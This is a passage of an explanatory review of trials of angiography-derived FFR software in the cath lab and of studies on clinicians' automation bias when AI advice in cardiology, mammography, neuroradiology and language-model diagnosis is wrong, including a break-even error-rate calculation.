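The ALL-RISE trial tested FFRangio, a CathWorks product now owned by Medtronic. William Fearon and colleagues enrolled 1,930 patients with narrowings of 50–90% and randomly assigned half to the software and half to a pressure wire. Within a year, 64 patients in the software group and 65 in the wire group had died, had a heart attack or needed an unplanned procedure to restore blood flow. The American College of Cardiology's *ALL-RISE* (2026) reports the rates as 6.9% and 7.1%.

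In this non-inferiority trial, the investigators aimed to rule out the software being worse than the standard method by more than 3.5 percentage points, a generous margin when the expected event rate is 7.5%. But Al Asnag (2026), in *ALL-RISE*, reports that the data ruled out anything worse than 2.1 points, so the software would also have passed a stricter test. Deaths were about equal (2.3% with software and 2.1% with the wire). Heart attacks were somewhat rarer with software (1.6% and 2.5%), though that difference could be due to chance.

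The software also saved a little time. The median procedure took 39 minutes instead of 42, with 9 minutes of X-ray instead of 12. Kirtane points out that a patient who turns out not to need a stent also avoids the wire, the larger guide catheter and the blood-thinning drug that goes with them.

Operators treated a considerably larger share of narrowings in the software group than in the wire group. The rates were 44.3% and 35.4%, according to a later summary by the American College of Cardiology. This is a quarter more treatment, or about nine more narrowings treated in every hundred, although Al Asnag calls the rate "slightly higher".

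Al Asnag suggests that a quarter more treatment made no difference to events because the extra narrowings were mostly near the threshold, where earlier trials found similar outcomes with and without immediate PCI. Among procedures, the trial counted only unplanned ones as events, so a stent placed because of the first reading did not count. A patient could therefore receive an unnecessary stent, take extra drugs to stop it clotting, and still be recorded as event-free. One year is also a short follow-up for a device that stays in for life. Event rates could be equal because the software caused overtreatment with few early consequences, or because the wire missed some narrowings that warranted a stent.

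Random error in the software's readings explains only a small part of the extra treatment. More narrowings have an FFR above 0.80 than below it, so errors move more of them down across that threshold than up. In Westra and colleagues' patients, FFR averaged 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.09. In a normal distribution with those values, 37% of narrowings are at 0.80 or below. Adding a random error of 0.05 raises this to 39%, a rise of two points compared with the nine-point gap in ALL-RISE. If the software also underestimated FFR by about 0.02 on average, that would be enough to produce the rest.

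Operators may also have contributed to the extra stents. *Angiography-derived versus wire-based fractional flow reserve for guiding coronary revascularization* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that operators have less confidence in a borderline value from software than in one from a wire, and so treat more readily. The trial was open-label, so operators knew which method they were using. If this explanation is right, some of the extra stents came from doctors who distrusted the software value, and it is hard to distinguish that from over-reliance by counting stents.

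A further complication is that 44.5% of patients in the wire group had the instantaneous wave-free ratio (iFR), a pressure ratio that needs no drug, instead of FFR. In an editorial described in the American College of Cardiology's *FFR in Focus* (2026), Bon-Kwon Koo notes that relying on only FFR or only a drug-free ratio can lead to different treatment decisions in nearly one in five patients.

The Japanese PROVISION trial also used FFRangio, but compared it only with wire FFR. Operators treated 41% of cases when they used the software and 38% when they used the wire, which may mean that the choice of comparison matters. But the trial had only 401 patients, too few to rule out a gap as wide as the one in ALL-RISE. The software took nine minutes, compared with eight for the wire.

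### FAVOR III Europe: more stents and more heart attacks

Patients did worse with QFR than with wire FFR in FAVOR III Europe, in which operators at 34 centres used either wire FFR or QFR, from the Dutch company Medis, in 2,000 patients. Within a year, 6.7% of the QFR group and 4.2% of the FFR group had died, had a heart attack or needed an unplanned procedure, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Functional Diagnostic Accuracy of Quantitative Flow Ratio in Online Assessment of Coronary Stenosis III Europe* (2024). Heart attacks made up much of the difference (3.7% and 2.0%). Operators treated 54.4% of patients in the QFR group and 45.8% in the FFR group, using 823 and 650 stents respectively. Procedures took 46 minutes in both groups.

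*Quantitative flow ratio versus fractional flow reserve for coronary revascularisation guidance* (Andersen, Sejr-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the trial's results do not support using QFR where FFR is available. Medis partly funded the trial. *Quantitative flow ratio versus fractional flow reserve* (Andersen, Holm and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap in event rates did not widen in the second year, when 3.2% of each group had an event. The two-year totals were 9.7% with QFR and 7.4% with FFR, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

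QFR seems to have overestimated some narrowings and underestimated others. In the circumflex artery and its branches, it classed 37.2% of narrowings as significant, compared with 15.4% for FFR, a difference that had not been described before. *Coronary revascularisation deferral based on quantitative flow ratio or fractional flow reserve* (Andersen, Holm and colleagues, 2025) found that patients left untreated because of QFR had more events than those left untreated because of FFR. Operators using QFR left fewer patients untreated, so those patients should have been the healthier group. Their worse results suggest that QFR missed some narrowings that needed a stent, though this comparison is weaker than the main one because patients were grouped by their test results rather than at random.

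The program's tendency to read low may have come partly from how busy operators used it. In *Repeatability and quality assessment of QFR in the FAVOR III Europe trial*, Kristensen, Holm and colleagues (2026) had specialists repeat 1,191 of the QFR analyses without knowing the original results. The median was 0.81 in the cath lab and 0.84 when the specialists repeated the analyses. The median wire reading in the other half of the trial was also 0.84. But Kristensen and colleagues judged that 92% of the original analyses had followed the instructions acceptably or better, so carelessness does not fully explain the low readings.

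The two sets of readings agreed on whether the narrowing was significant in only 72% of vessels. Most differences between them lay between −0.26 and 0.29, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.14, or about 0.10 for each reading if both were equally uncertain. With an error of 0.10, the man with a true FFR of 0.82 would have a 42% chance of a reading that supports a stent. The true error may be larger, because two readings of the same poor film can share an error that only a pressure wire would reveal.

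### Why one product's trial does not validate another

The fourth trial, FAST III, tested vFFR in 2,211 patients. *Angiography-Based Physiology to Guide Coronary Revascularization* (Daemen, van der Eijk and colleagues, 2026) reports an event rate of 7.5% in both groups. The definition of an event varies slightly among the trials in the table.

| Trial | Software | Patients | Events at one year (software / wire) | Treated (software / wire) |
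|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALL-RISE | FFRangio | 1,930 | 6.9% / 7.1% | 44.3% / 35.4% of narrowings |
| PROVISION | FFRangio | 401 | 8.4% / 10.1% | 41% / 38% of cases |
| FAST III | vFFR | 2,211 | 7.5% / 7.5% | More with software |
| FAVOR III Europe | QFR | 2,000 | 6.7% / 4.2% | 54.4% / 45.8% of patients |

Zhong and colleagues combined all four trials. Operators treated 43.6% of narrowings when guided by software and 35.1% when guided by a wire, and the difference was fairly consistent across trials. The combined risk of death, heart attack or repeat procedure with software was 1.07 times the risk with a wire, but the plausible range was 0.91 to 1.27. They calculated that settling whether the risks differ would take about 75,000 patients. The result also averages three products, so it is of little use to a hospital that owns one of them.

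The products work on the same principle, but they trace arteries and estimate flow differently, so they can make different errors. A trial of FFRangio therefore can't show whether QFR is safe or whether, for example, it overestimates disease in the circumflex. The same applies to some extent to different versions of one product. Kirtane says the FFRangio he first used in validation studies was very different from the current one, and he was reassured that the trial had tested the version in his own cath lab. He thinks it is an advantage that software can be revised quickly, provided the underlying algorithm stays the same.

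The trials also enrolled different patients. About a third of those in FAVOR III Europe had come in with a recent heart attack or unstable angina, compared with about a tenth in ALL-RISE. The review *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* therefore warns against applying the ALL-RISE result to emergency patients. Another review, *The Contemporary Role of Intracoronary Physiological Assessment*, attributes the conflicting results to differences in method and comparison rather than to a general failure of wire-free measurement.

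That is a reasonable reading, but luck may have played a part too. The QFR group's event rate of 6.7% was lower than the rate in either group of ALL-RISE. QFR failed because the wire group in its own trial had an unusually low rate of 4.2%. Patients and definitions differ too much between the trials for this comparison to show that QFR works as well as FFRangio, but the difference between the two is less certain than the trials' main results suggest. Only a trial that randomly assigned patients to one or the other could measure it.

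Most operators don't use a pressure wire, so it also matters how QFR compares with judging the angiogram by eye. In the earlier FAVOR III China trial, patients did better when operators used QFR than when they judged by eye. European guidelines recommended QFR in 2024, partly because of that trial. Both results can be true, since QFR can be better than judging by eye and worse than the wire. A hospital that already uses pressure wires would have little reason to switch to QFR, while one that never uses them might still benefit.

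### Did operators check the numbers?

The four trials provide little evidence about over-reliance. Their protocols called for treatment at 0.80 or below and no treatment above it, so an operator who acted on a wrong reading was following the protocol. Each patient also had only one of the two measurements, so nobody can identify the patients for whom the software was wrong.

In an editorial on PROVISION, Damien Collison calls for long-term follow-up of patients in whom the wire and the software disagree. Such a study would show whether the software's errors harm patients. Experiments that give clinicians deliberately wrong advice are better suited to detecting over-reliance.

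Kwon and colleagues came closer to observing how cardiologists check a measurement, though their main interest was convenience. Ten interventional cardiologists in South Korea used Medipixel's MPXA-2000 program to measure narrowings in 180 patients. The cardiologists could choose another view or frame and redraw the outline of the artery. In about two-thirds of the angiograms, they accepted the frame and made few changes to the outline.

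The cardiologists may have left outlines unchanged because the software was usually right or because they did not check them carefully. The software's stenosis percentages correlated only moderately with those of an expert who had measured the same narrowings by hand. Kwon and colleagues did not report whether the unchanged outlines were accurate. The cardiologists knew which view and frame the expert had chosen, so their agreement with the expert on the view in 81% of cases is not independent evidence of good judgement.

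The reported times with the software are inconsistent. The results section gives 1.5 seconds per analysis, compared with 88 seconds by hand, but the discussion gives 1.5 minutes. Nobody can properly inspect the outline of an artery in 1.5 seconds, so if that figure is right, either the measurement left out part of the work or the outlines were hardly checked. If 1.5 minutes is right, the software saved no time.

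Nine of the cardiologists rated the program on a standard usability questionnaire, giving it an average of 66.7 out of 100, which counts as marginally acceptable. Three scores were in the acceptable range. Two were in the unacceptable range, apparently because those cardiologists had trouble using the web-based program. All the patients had simple, stable disease in one artery, and Medipixel partly funded the study. The questionnaire measured ease of use, and users may check a program less if it is pleasant to use than if it is awkward.

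The same software was tested in FLASH, a randomised trial of about 400 patients. Stents placed with its help opened the artery about as wide as those placed with optical coherence tomography, which uses light to take pictures from inside the artery. This result supports using the software to choose and position a stent, but does not show whether the patient needed one.

### Choosing which patients have an angiogram

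Software can also affect treatment before the patient reaches the cath lab. The PROTEUS trial in the UK tested EchoGo Pro, which reads stress echocardiograms. These are ultrasound films of the heart at rest and then working harder because of exercise or a drug. If part of the muscle stops moving normally, a narrowed artery may be reducing its blood supply. EchoGo Pro classifies the patient as at high or low risk of severe coronary disease, or rejects the images as too poor to read. Clinicians in one group received its report alongside their own reading, and those in the other worked without it.

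*PROTEUS* (2024) tested whether clinicians with the software selected patients for angiography at least about as well as clinicians without it, and could not show that they did. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that 27 of 36 referrals were correct without the software (75%) and 34 of 49 were correct with it (69%). It also reports that clinicians without the software failed to refer 22 patients who later had an event, compared with 19 for clinicians with it.

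The group with the software had seven more correct referrals, six more unnecessary ones and three fewer missed patients. This is roughly what we would expect if the software made clinicians slightly more willing to refer, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Whether such a change is an improvement depends on how one weighs a missed heart attack against an unnecessary angiogram.

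In a statement from the European Society of Cardiology, lead author Ross Upton emphasised possible benefits for less experienced clinicians and for difficult cases. The trial's report also mentions centres that perform few stress echocardiograms. These benefits are plausible because people with less practice have more to gain from help, though they may also be less able to recognise bad advice. A new trial would need to confirm the subgroup results, since this one missed its main target.

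Frings (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, used data from 854 PROTEUS patients whose clinicians had the software. This software rejected the images of 222 patients (26%) and gave no answer for them, whereas clinicians found only ten readings inconclusive. The software couldn't mislead clinicians about those 222 patients, but it couldn't help with them either, and Frings expects such failures to reduce clinicians' trust.

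The software and the clinicians agreed on 512 patients (60%) and disagreed on 113 (13%). They agreed on 82% of cases when the rejected and inconclusive ones are left out. Chance alone would produce much of this agreement, because most of the patients had a normal test. Two readers who diagnosed disease at random, but at the same rates as these clinicians and this software, would agree 74% of the time. Clinicians judged 115 of the patients the software could read to be abnormal, and the software classed only 38 of these as high risk.

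Agreement between clinicians and EchoGo Pro was lower for patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or known coronary disease. Frings points out that clinicians know a patient's history, while EchoGo Pro uses only the images. Knowing the history could make a clinician's reading more accurate, or it could lead the clinician to see an abnormality that isn't there. Frings did not compare the disagreements with later angiograms, so the study does not show which readings were correct.

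The figures also do not show whether the software changed clinicians' minds. If a clinician thought a scan was abnormal, saw "low risk" and changed her mind, the data would list the case as agreement, so the agreements could include cases of over-reliance. The 113 disagreements show that clinicians did not always follow the software, but some may have been right to resist it while others may have ignored a useful warning.

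### What cardiologists say they would do

Frings also surveyed 61 UK consultant cardiologists with expertise in stress echocardiography about imaginary cases in which an unspecified AI tool contradicted them. When they had diagnosed coronary disease and the tool had not, they said they would need, on average, to be 69% confident in their own diagnosis to take no further action. When the tool had found disease and they had not, the figure was 65%. Years of experience made no clear difference. In the first situation, the self-confidence respondents required before overruling the AI was about eight percentage points higher for each step up a five-point scale of confidence in AI.

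Most respondents said they would order more tests, ask a colleague or go back through the patient's records, and few said they would do nothing. Respondents worried about wrong diagnoses, unnecessary treatment and legal responsibility, which they expected to remain with the cardiologist. Frings interprets the answers as showing a tendency to seek confirmation rather than automation bias.

A questionnaire isn't enough to support this conclusion. The respondents had already made their own diagnosis, and they knew the tool disagreed with it because the question stated this. In practice, a clinician may see the software's answer first and never form a separate view. Respondents also had no waiting list to manage, and choosing a second opinion on a questionnaire used no resources. The survey is good evidence that cardiologists think they should check, but weaker evidence that they do so in practice.

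The answers also describe ultrasound specialists, whose situation differs from that of a cath lab operator. An operator who doubts a software FFR can usually pass a pressure wire and measure FFR directly within minutes. This loses the time the software was supposed to save, and she will do it only if she has doubts. She would have little reason to doubt a reading of 0.79 for the man whose true FFR is 0.82, because both figures are believable for a narrowing that looks moderate.

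### Advice from language models

General language models can comment on almost any decision in the cath lab, including complications for which no specialised software exists. *AI in the Hot Seat* (2026) describes a test with 12 written scenarios about problems during the treatment of a 55-year-old with a heart attack affecting the underside of the heart. Seven models answered in July 2024, as did five interventional cardiologists with less than two years of independent practice. Thirty experienced colleagues, who believed that all the answers came from trainees, then scored every answer from 0 (unsafe) to 10 (best).

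| Who answered | Average total out of 120 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 87.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 80.8 |
| Five early-career cardiologists | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2 (DeepSeek) | 78.7 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 73.7 |
| Qwen 2 72B (Alibaba) | 66.2 |
| Bing Copilot (Microsoft) | 64.3 |
| Gemini Ultra 1.0 (Google) | 59.0 |

Newer models have replaced all seven, so the ranking does not show which company's model is best now. The wide spread still matters because all seven were well-known products that a doctor could have consulted that summer, and a doctor who picked the weakest would have received much worse advice than a junior colleague could give.

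GPT-4o's lead over the cardiologists was barely significant, with a plausible range from zero to 13 points. The models also had help from instructions to reason step by step, which the cardiologists were not given, and from an interventional cardiologist who removed disclaimers and chatty phrases from their answers so that the judges would not recognise them. The scenarios were entirely in writing, so nobody had to read an angiogram or an electrocardiogram, or decide while a patient's blood pressure was falling.

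Average scores can also hide a dangerous answer. GPT-4o averaged 7.3 points per scenario, which is compatible with good advice in 11 cases and a serious mistake in the twelfth. The cardiologists' average of 6.7 could hide a similar mistake. For a patient, the worst answer matters more than the average, and its effect depends on whether the operator recognises it as bad. Judges in this study scored the advice, but no operator had to decide whether to follow it.

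## What happens when the advice is wrong?

Measuring over-reliance requires knowing which advice was wrong. Some researchers have searched medical records for past software mistakes and checked how doctors responded. Others have run experiments that showed doctors advice the researchers knew was wrong. The records studies mainly involve electrocardiograms, which computers have interpreted for many years, and the experiments mainly involve radiology.

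### Computer-read electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Many ECG machines also print a suggested diagnosis, which a doctor should confirm or correct. Suppose a man has harmless extra heartbeats, but the printout reads "atrial fibrillation", an irregular rhythm that can let clots form in the heart. Treatment for this often includes a drug that makes the blood less likely to clot. If his doctor accepts the printout and prescribes this drug, the man takes on a risk of bleeding without any benefit.

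*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) reports a second reading of 2,298 ECGs, from 1,085 patients, that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The computer had mislabelled at least one ECG for 382 of the patients (35%). For 92 of these (24%), the doctor who ordered the ECG had not corrected the mistake. As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including rhythm drugs and anticoagulants (drugs against clotting), and 90 had unnecessary tests. For 43 patients, the false reading led to a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation. This diagnosis is hard to remove because the condition comes and goes, so a normal ECG the following month doesn't contradict it.

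Doctors in Swedish primary care used better software but corrected a smaller share of its mistakes. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a 2019 study, the computer's interpretation was wrong for 89 of 988 patients (9%). The doctors did not correct 36 of these errors (40%), and 12 patients took anticoagulants they did not need.

Doctors may check reliable software less, but the two studies can't establish this because they covered different doctors, patients and programs. Many of the Swedish errors also concerned atrial flutter, a related rhythm that the computer got wrong more often than fibrillation. Still, a more accurate program can do less harm even if its users catch fewer of its mistakes. About 12 in every 1,000 Swedish patients with such a reading took an anticoagulant needlessly, while about 36 in every 1,000 of Bogun's patients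 received some inappropriate treatment.

Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who read the same ECGs without a printed diagnosis. Some doctors would have made the same mistake without one, so the 24% and 40% include ordinary misreadings as well as those caused by automation bias. Both studies also started from ECGs on which the computer had reported an abnormal rhythm, so they could not count the cases it missed.

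Missed cases matter more when clinicians use an ECG to decide whether a patient with a suspected heart attack should go straight to the cath lab. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* cites a test of a computer program on 200 ECGs recorded before the patients reached hospital. The program raised no false alarms, but it missed 42 of the 100 heart attacks of the type that needs an emergency procedure. The most common printouts in those cases were "data quality prohibits interpretation" and "abnormal ECG unconfirmed". These are unhelpful but less dangerous than a misleading "normal ECG" would be, because they give a paramedic a reason to send the tracing to a cardiologist.

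The error rates in these studies reflect the programs in use at the time. The studies remain relevant because doctors who could see the tracing, and whose job was to check it, still left a quarter or more of the mistakes uncorrected.

### Planted errors in mammograms

Medical records can't show what a doctor would have decided if the software had given different advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues controlled the advice while 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggested category for each image appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

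| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, a typical inexperienced radiologist rated two or three correctly and a very experienced one five or six. The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, and *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (RSNA, 2023) quotes Dratsch as surprised that the suggestions affected them too. A rating one category off counts as wrong, so the figures do not mean that inexperienced radiologists missed four cancers in five. A cath lab experiment would have the same problem if it marked an estimate of 60% as wrong because the reference was 70%.

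The radiologists never rated the mammograms without a suggestion, a limitation the team acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If novices would have scored 70% alone, for example, right suggestions raised their score by about 10 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 50.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulation, this one with a baseline, in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were unaided. It also states that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. This figure presumably refers to odds, because probability could increase tenfold only if unaided accuracy was 10% or lower. At a baseline of 60%, for example, ten times the odds would mean about 94%. *Black Box Warning* mentions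 a similar result for electronic prescribing, where wrong alerts increased the number of prescribing errors overall.

Doctors may be no more likely to accept wrong advice from software than from people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in either case. A junior operator is presumably influenced about as much by a senior colleague calling a narrowing "70%" as by seeing 70% on a screen, but the software produces a reading for every patient.

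### Cancers that the software did not mark

Dratsch's radiologists received a wrong category for the whole mammogram. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied software that only marks suspicious areas. Ten readers from England's breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read them again with marks from a commercial product, while cameras tracked their eyes. The team deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 healthy cases in which it had marked something.

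On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers that they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software, or from ten cancers to five or six. The software failed to mark the right place but made no false statement about these cancers, and readers overlooked cancers that they had noticed unaided six weeks earlier.

On these cases the readers' gaze also paused slightly less often, at 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 unaided. Taib's team, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), suggests that readers searched less when the software failed to highlight the correct area. But a 6% drop in the rate of pauses seems too small to explain why they missed nearly half of the cancers they had previously found. Perhaps some readers looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the software had left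 it unmarked. Telling people to look longer would be less likely to correct that error than a failure to look.

On the 14 healthy cases with a false mark, specificity (the share that readers correctly cleared) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. The low starting figure shows that these mammograms were hard for people as well as software to read correctly. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of them. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did when the software displayed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured them. They had also seen every image before, because the unaided round always came first.

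### False alarms in the arteries of the brain

In a German study, false alarms did mislead some readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used magnetic resonance scans of the arteries in the head and software to detect aneurysms, which are bulges that can burst. These scans resemble coronary angiograms more than mammograms do, because they also show curving, branching vessels. Of the ten false alarms, five were loops in an artery, three were harmless widenings where a branch begins, and two were tiny branches.

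Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. When using the software, they were told to look at its marks before the original images. The three inexperienced readers made 30 judgements in each round on the places the software had falsely marked. They were certain that no aneurysm was there 19 times without the software but only seven times with it, and they recommended a follow-up scan nine times without it and 21 times with it. The three moderately experienced readers were certain 18 times without the software and 14 times with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The three very experienced readers were certain 19 times in both rounds.

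The software also raised the inexperienced readers' detection of real aneurysms from 69% to 100% and shortened the average reading from 179 to 136 seconds. The gain in detection was partly due to the test's design, because the team had selected scans on which the software had found a real aneurysm. A reader could have scored well on detection by copying every mark. Many of the radiologists assumed that the manufacturer had designed the product to miss very little, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook. Taib's results suggest that they should have been more concerned about these misses.

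Two radiologists told Kim's team that they would feel obliged to follow up anything the software had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of possible legal consequences. The extra scans they ordered would look like over-reliance in the data, even though they had doubted the software. Similarly, an operator might put in a stent because not doing so would be awkward to explain in court with a software FFR of 0.79 on record.

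### Wrong advice in words

Language models give advice in sentences, often with an explanation. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*. Four radiologists read reports on MRI scans of the carotid arteries, which carry blood through the neck to the brain. From the text alone, they assigned the deposits in each artery to one of six classes. The most important class, type VI, includes deposits that have bled internally or ruptured at the surface, and it carries a higher risk of stroke.

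The radiologists classified 400 arteries unaided, then with a small model (Qwen3-8B) and a large one (DeepSeek-R1). The two junior readers matched the experts' classification for 61.75% of arteries without help, 83.12% with the small model and 87.75% with the large one. The two senior readers matched it for 77.00%, 87.50% and 92.25%.

Among the juniors' 800 readings, 33 (4.1%) were correct without AI and wrong with it. Correct readings rose overall by about 170 with the small model and 210 with the large one, so between 200 and 240 must have changed from wrong to correct, six or seven for every one lost. Most of the losses involved neighbouring classes, and 12 of the 33 were type IV–V deposits that the juniors upgraded to type VI. Some of these readings might have changed without AI, since people often answer differently when they see a borderline case again. The radiologists did not repeat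 the unaided round, so the number is unknown.

Working alone, DeepSeek-R1 was right for 87.4% of arteries, almost exactly what the juniors scored with its help, as we would expect if they mostly copied it. The seniors scored about five points higher than the model, so they must have overruled some of its mistakes. The comparison is rough, because the model's score covers all 433 patients and the readers' scores cover a selection of 200. Wang and colleagues also didn't report how often the juniors followed the model when it was wrong, which would have been the most direct measure of over-reliance.

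*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians could see the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

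Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in marked the answers. The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the altered advice. Only three of the altered group's six cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. If the group also scored 84.9% on the three cases without errors, it must have averaged 61.7% on the other three, a fall of 23 percentage points. Even that figure includes participants who never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

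The course did not prevent the harm. Every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm. There was also no group without access to ChatGPT, so the fall is measured against results with good advice, as in Dratsch's experiment.

Physicians can also fail to benefit from a model that is usually right. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 attending and resident physicians worked through difficult written cases. Half of the physicians used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, yet GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have relied on the model too little, dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have written poor prompts. The trial did not measure which was responsible.

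### What experience protects against

Experience reduced the influence of wrong advice in most of these experiments. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging with 20 residents at two levels of training, found a particularly large difference. The odds of automation bias at the higher level were about a tenth of those at the lower level (odds ratio 0.09). The sample was small and the cases were written descriptions rather than images, so the true effect could be much weaker.

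Taib's readers are the exception. They were about as experienced as Dratsch's top group, but when the software missed cancers that they could find alone, they missed nearly half of them too. The type of error may explain the difference. An experienced neuroradiologist can recognise a harmless loop in an artery within seconds of the software marking it, but to find something the software missed, a reader has to search the whole image without its help. Dratsch's results fit this explanation to some extent, because novices were more easily swayed than experts by suggestions that were too high. The explanation remains a guess because each study had so few experts (five in Dratsch's and three in Kim's).

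Most operators in a cath lab resemble the experienced readers more than the novices, at least when they judge the width of an artery. An FFR estimate is different because even twenty years of reading angiograms does not enable anyone to see a pressure drop on film. Operators can check whether the software has traced the artery properly, but if the tracing looks right and the calculated number is wrong, their experience probably does little to help them catch the error.

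### How often can the advice be wrong?

Right advice helps and wrong advice harms, so the value of a tool depends on how often it is wrong. Let R be a doctor's accuracy when the advice is right, W the accuracy when it is wrong, and U the accuracy with no advice. If a fraction e of the advice is wrong, the doctor's overall accuracy with the tool is:

(1 − e)R + eW

The tool breaks even when this equals U. Rearranging gives R − U = e(R − W), so the break-even error rate is:

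e* = (R − U) / (R − W)

If the tool is wrong more often than this break-even rate, the doctor would do better without it. Dratsch's experiment provides R and W but not U. Assuming that the radiologists would have rated 75% of mammograms correctly unaided, the break-even rate is (79.7 − 75) / (79.7 − 19.8), or about 8%, for the inexperienced group and 7.3/36.8, or about 20%, for the very experienced group. In the experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. At that rate, the formula gives an overall accuracy of 62% for the inexperienced group and 71% for the very experienced group. Both figures are below the assumed 75%, so both groups would have done better alone.

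These results depend heavily on the assumed 75%.

| Radiologists | Break-even if U is 70% | If U is 75% | If U is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 16% | 8% | The tool never helps |
| Moderately experienced | 20% | 11% | 2% |
| Very experienced | 33% | 20% | 6% |

Each column gives experts and novices the same unaided accuracy, which makes experts seem able to tolerate more errors in the advice. But experts are presumably more accurate than novices without help. If novices score 70% alone and experts 80%, their break-even rates are 16% and 6%, so novices can tolerate more errors. This is because experts have less to gain from good advice, even though they resist bad advice better.

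By the same formula, over-reliance does not always reduce accuracy. An operator who always follows the software on whether a narrowing's FFR is 0.80 or below is 100% accurate when the software is right and 0% accurate when it is wrong, so e* = 1 − U. Following it blindly improves her accuracy whenever it makes fewer mistakes than she would alone. If she is right 88% of the time unaided, like Grib and colleagues' cardiologists, the break-even rate is 12%. FFRangio and vFFR were wrong about 8% and 10% of the time, though on different narrowings. On these rough figures, an operator would do slightly better to trust either product than her own eye, though she needs neither if she has a pressure wire to measure FFR directly.

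The simple formula assumes that the cases on which the software fails are no harder than the rest. But a film with overlapping vessels or too little dye is likely to mislead both the software and the operator. Wrong advice then reduces accuracy less, because the operator might have been wrong anyway. If Dratsch's novices could rate 75% of ordinary mammograms correctly but only 40% of those on which the software failed, wrong advice would lower their accuracy by 20 percentage points instead of 55. Their break-even rate would rise from 8% to 4.7 / (4.7 + 20.2), or about 19%. Taib's false alarms were hard cases of this kind, since unaided readers cleared only 21% of them.

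However, the formula treats all mistakes as equally serious. Suppose that a mistake caused by wrong advice, such as an overlooked left main stenosis, does three times as much harm as one prevented by right advice, such as an unnecessary check with a pressure wire. The novices' break-even rate then falls from 8% to 4.7 / (4.7 + 3 × 55.2), or about 3%. A hospital using this calculation has to decide how harmful each kind of error is, because accuracy figures don't measure harm.

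Unaided accuracy may not stay constant either. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced specialists who perform colonoscopies in Poland. In procedures without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients during the three months before AI came into routine use at their centres, and in 22.4% during the three months after. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of this drop, and Sánchez found no other study that had tested the question directly. If the loss of skill is real, U falls and the break-even error rate rises, so the same software would look more worthwhile only because its users had become worse without it.

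### How far the results apply to the cath lab

Dratsch's radiologists judged suggestions from a fictitious system after ten correct examples had encouraged them to trust it. Kim's team also showed its readers five correct findings before the test. People who use a product every day learn where it tends to fail, which should make them harder to mislead, but they may also stop checking after months without seeing a mistake. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to good software might not notice when an update makes it worse.

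The experiments also contained far more errors than most products would make. Wrong advice affected 30% of the cases in Dratsch's main set, 47% in Taib's study, half of the scans in Kim's and half of the altered group's cases in Qazi's. Researchers need many errors to measure their effect with few participants. The break-even formula can adjust for how often errors occur, but not for any effect of that frequency on readers' behaviour. Readers who see an error in every third case may become suspicious. If so, W would be lower with a product that is rarely wrong, and the experiments would understate the harm from each mistake.

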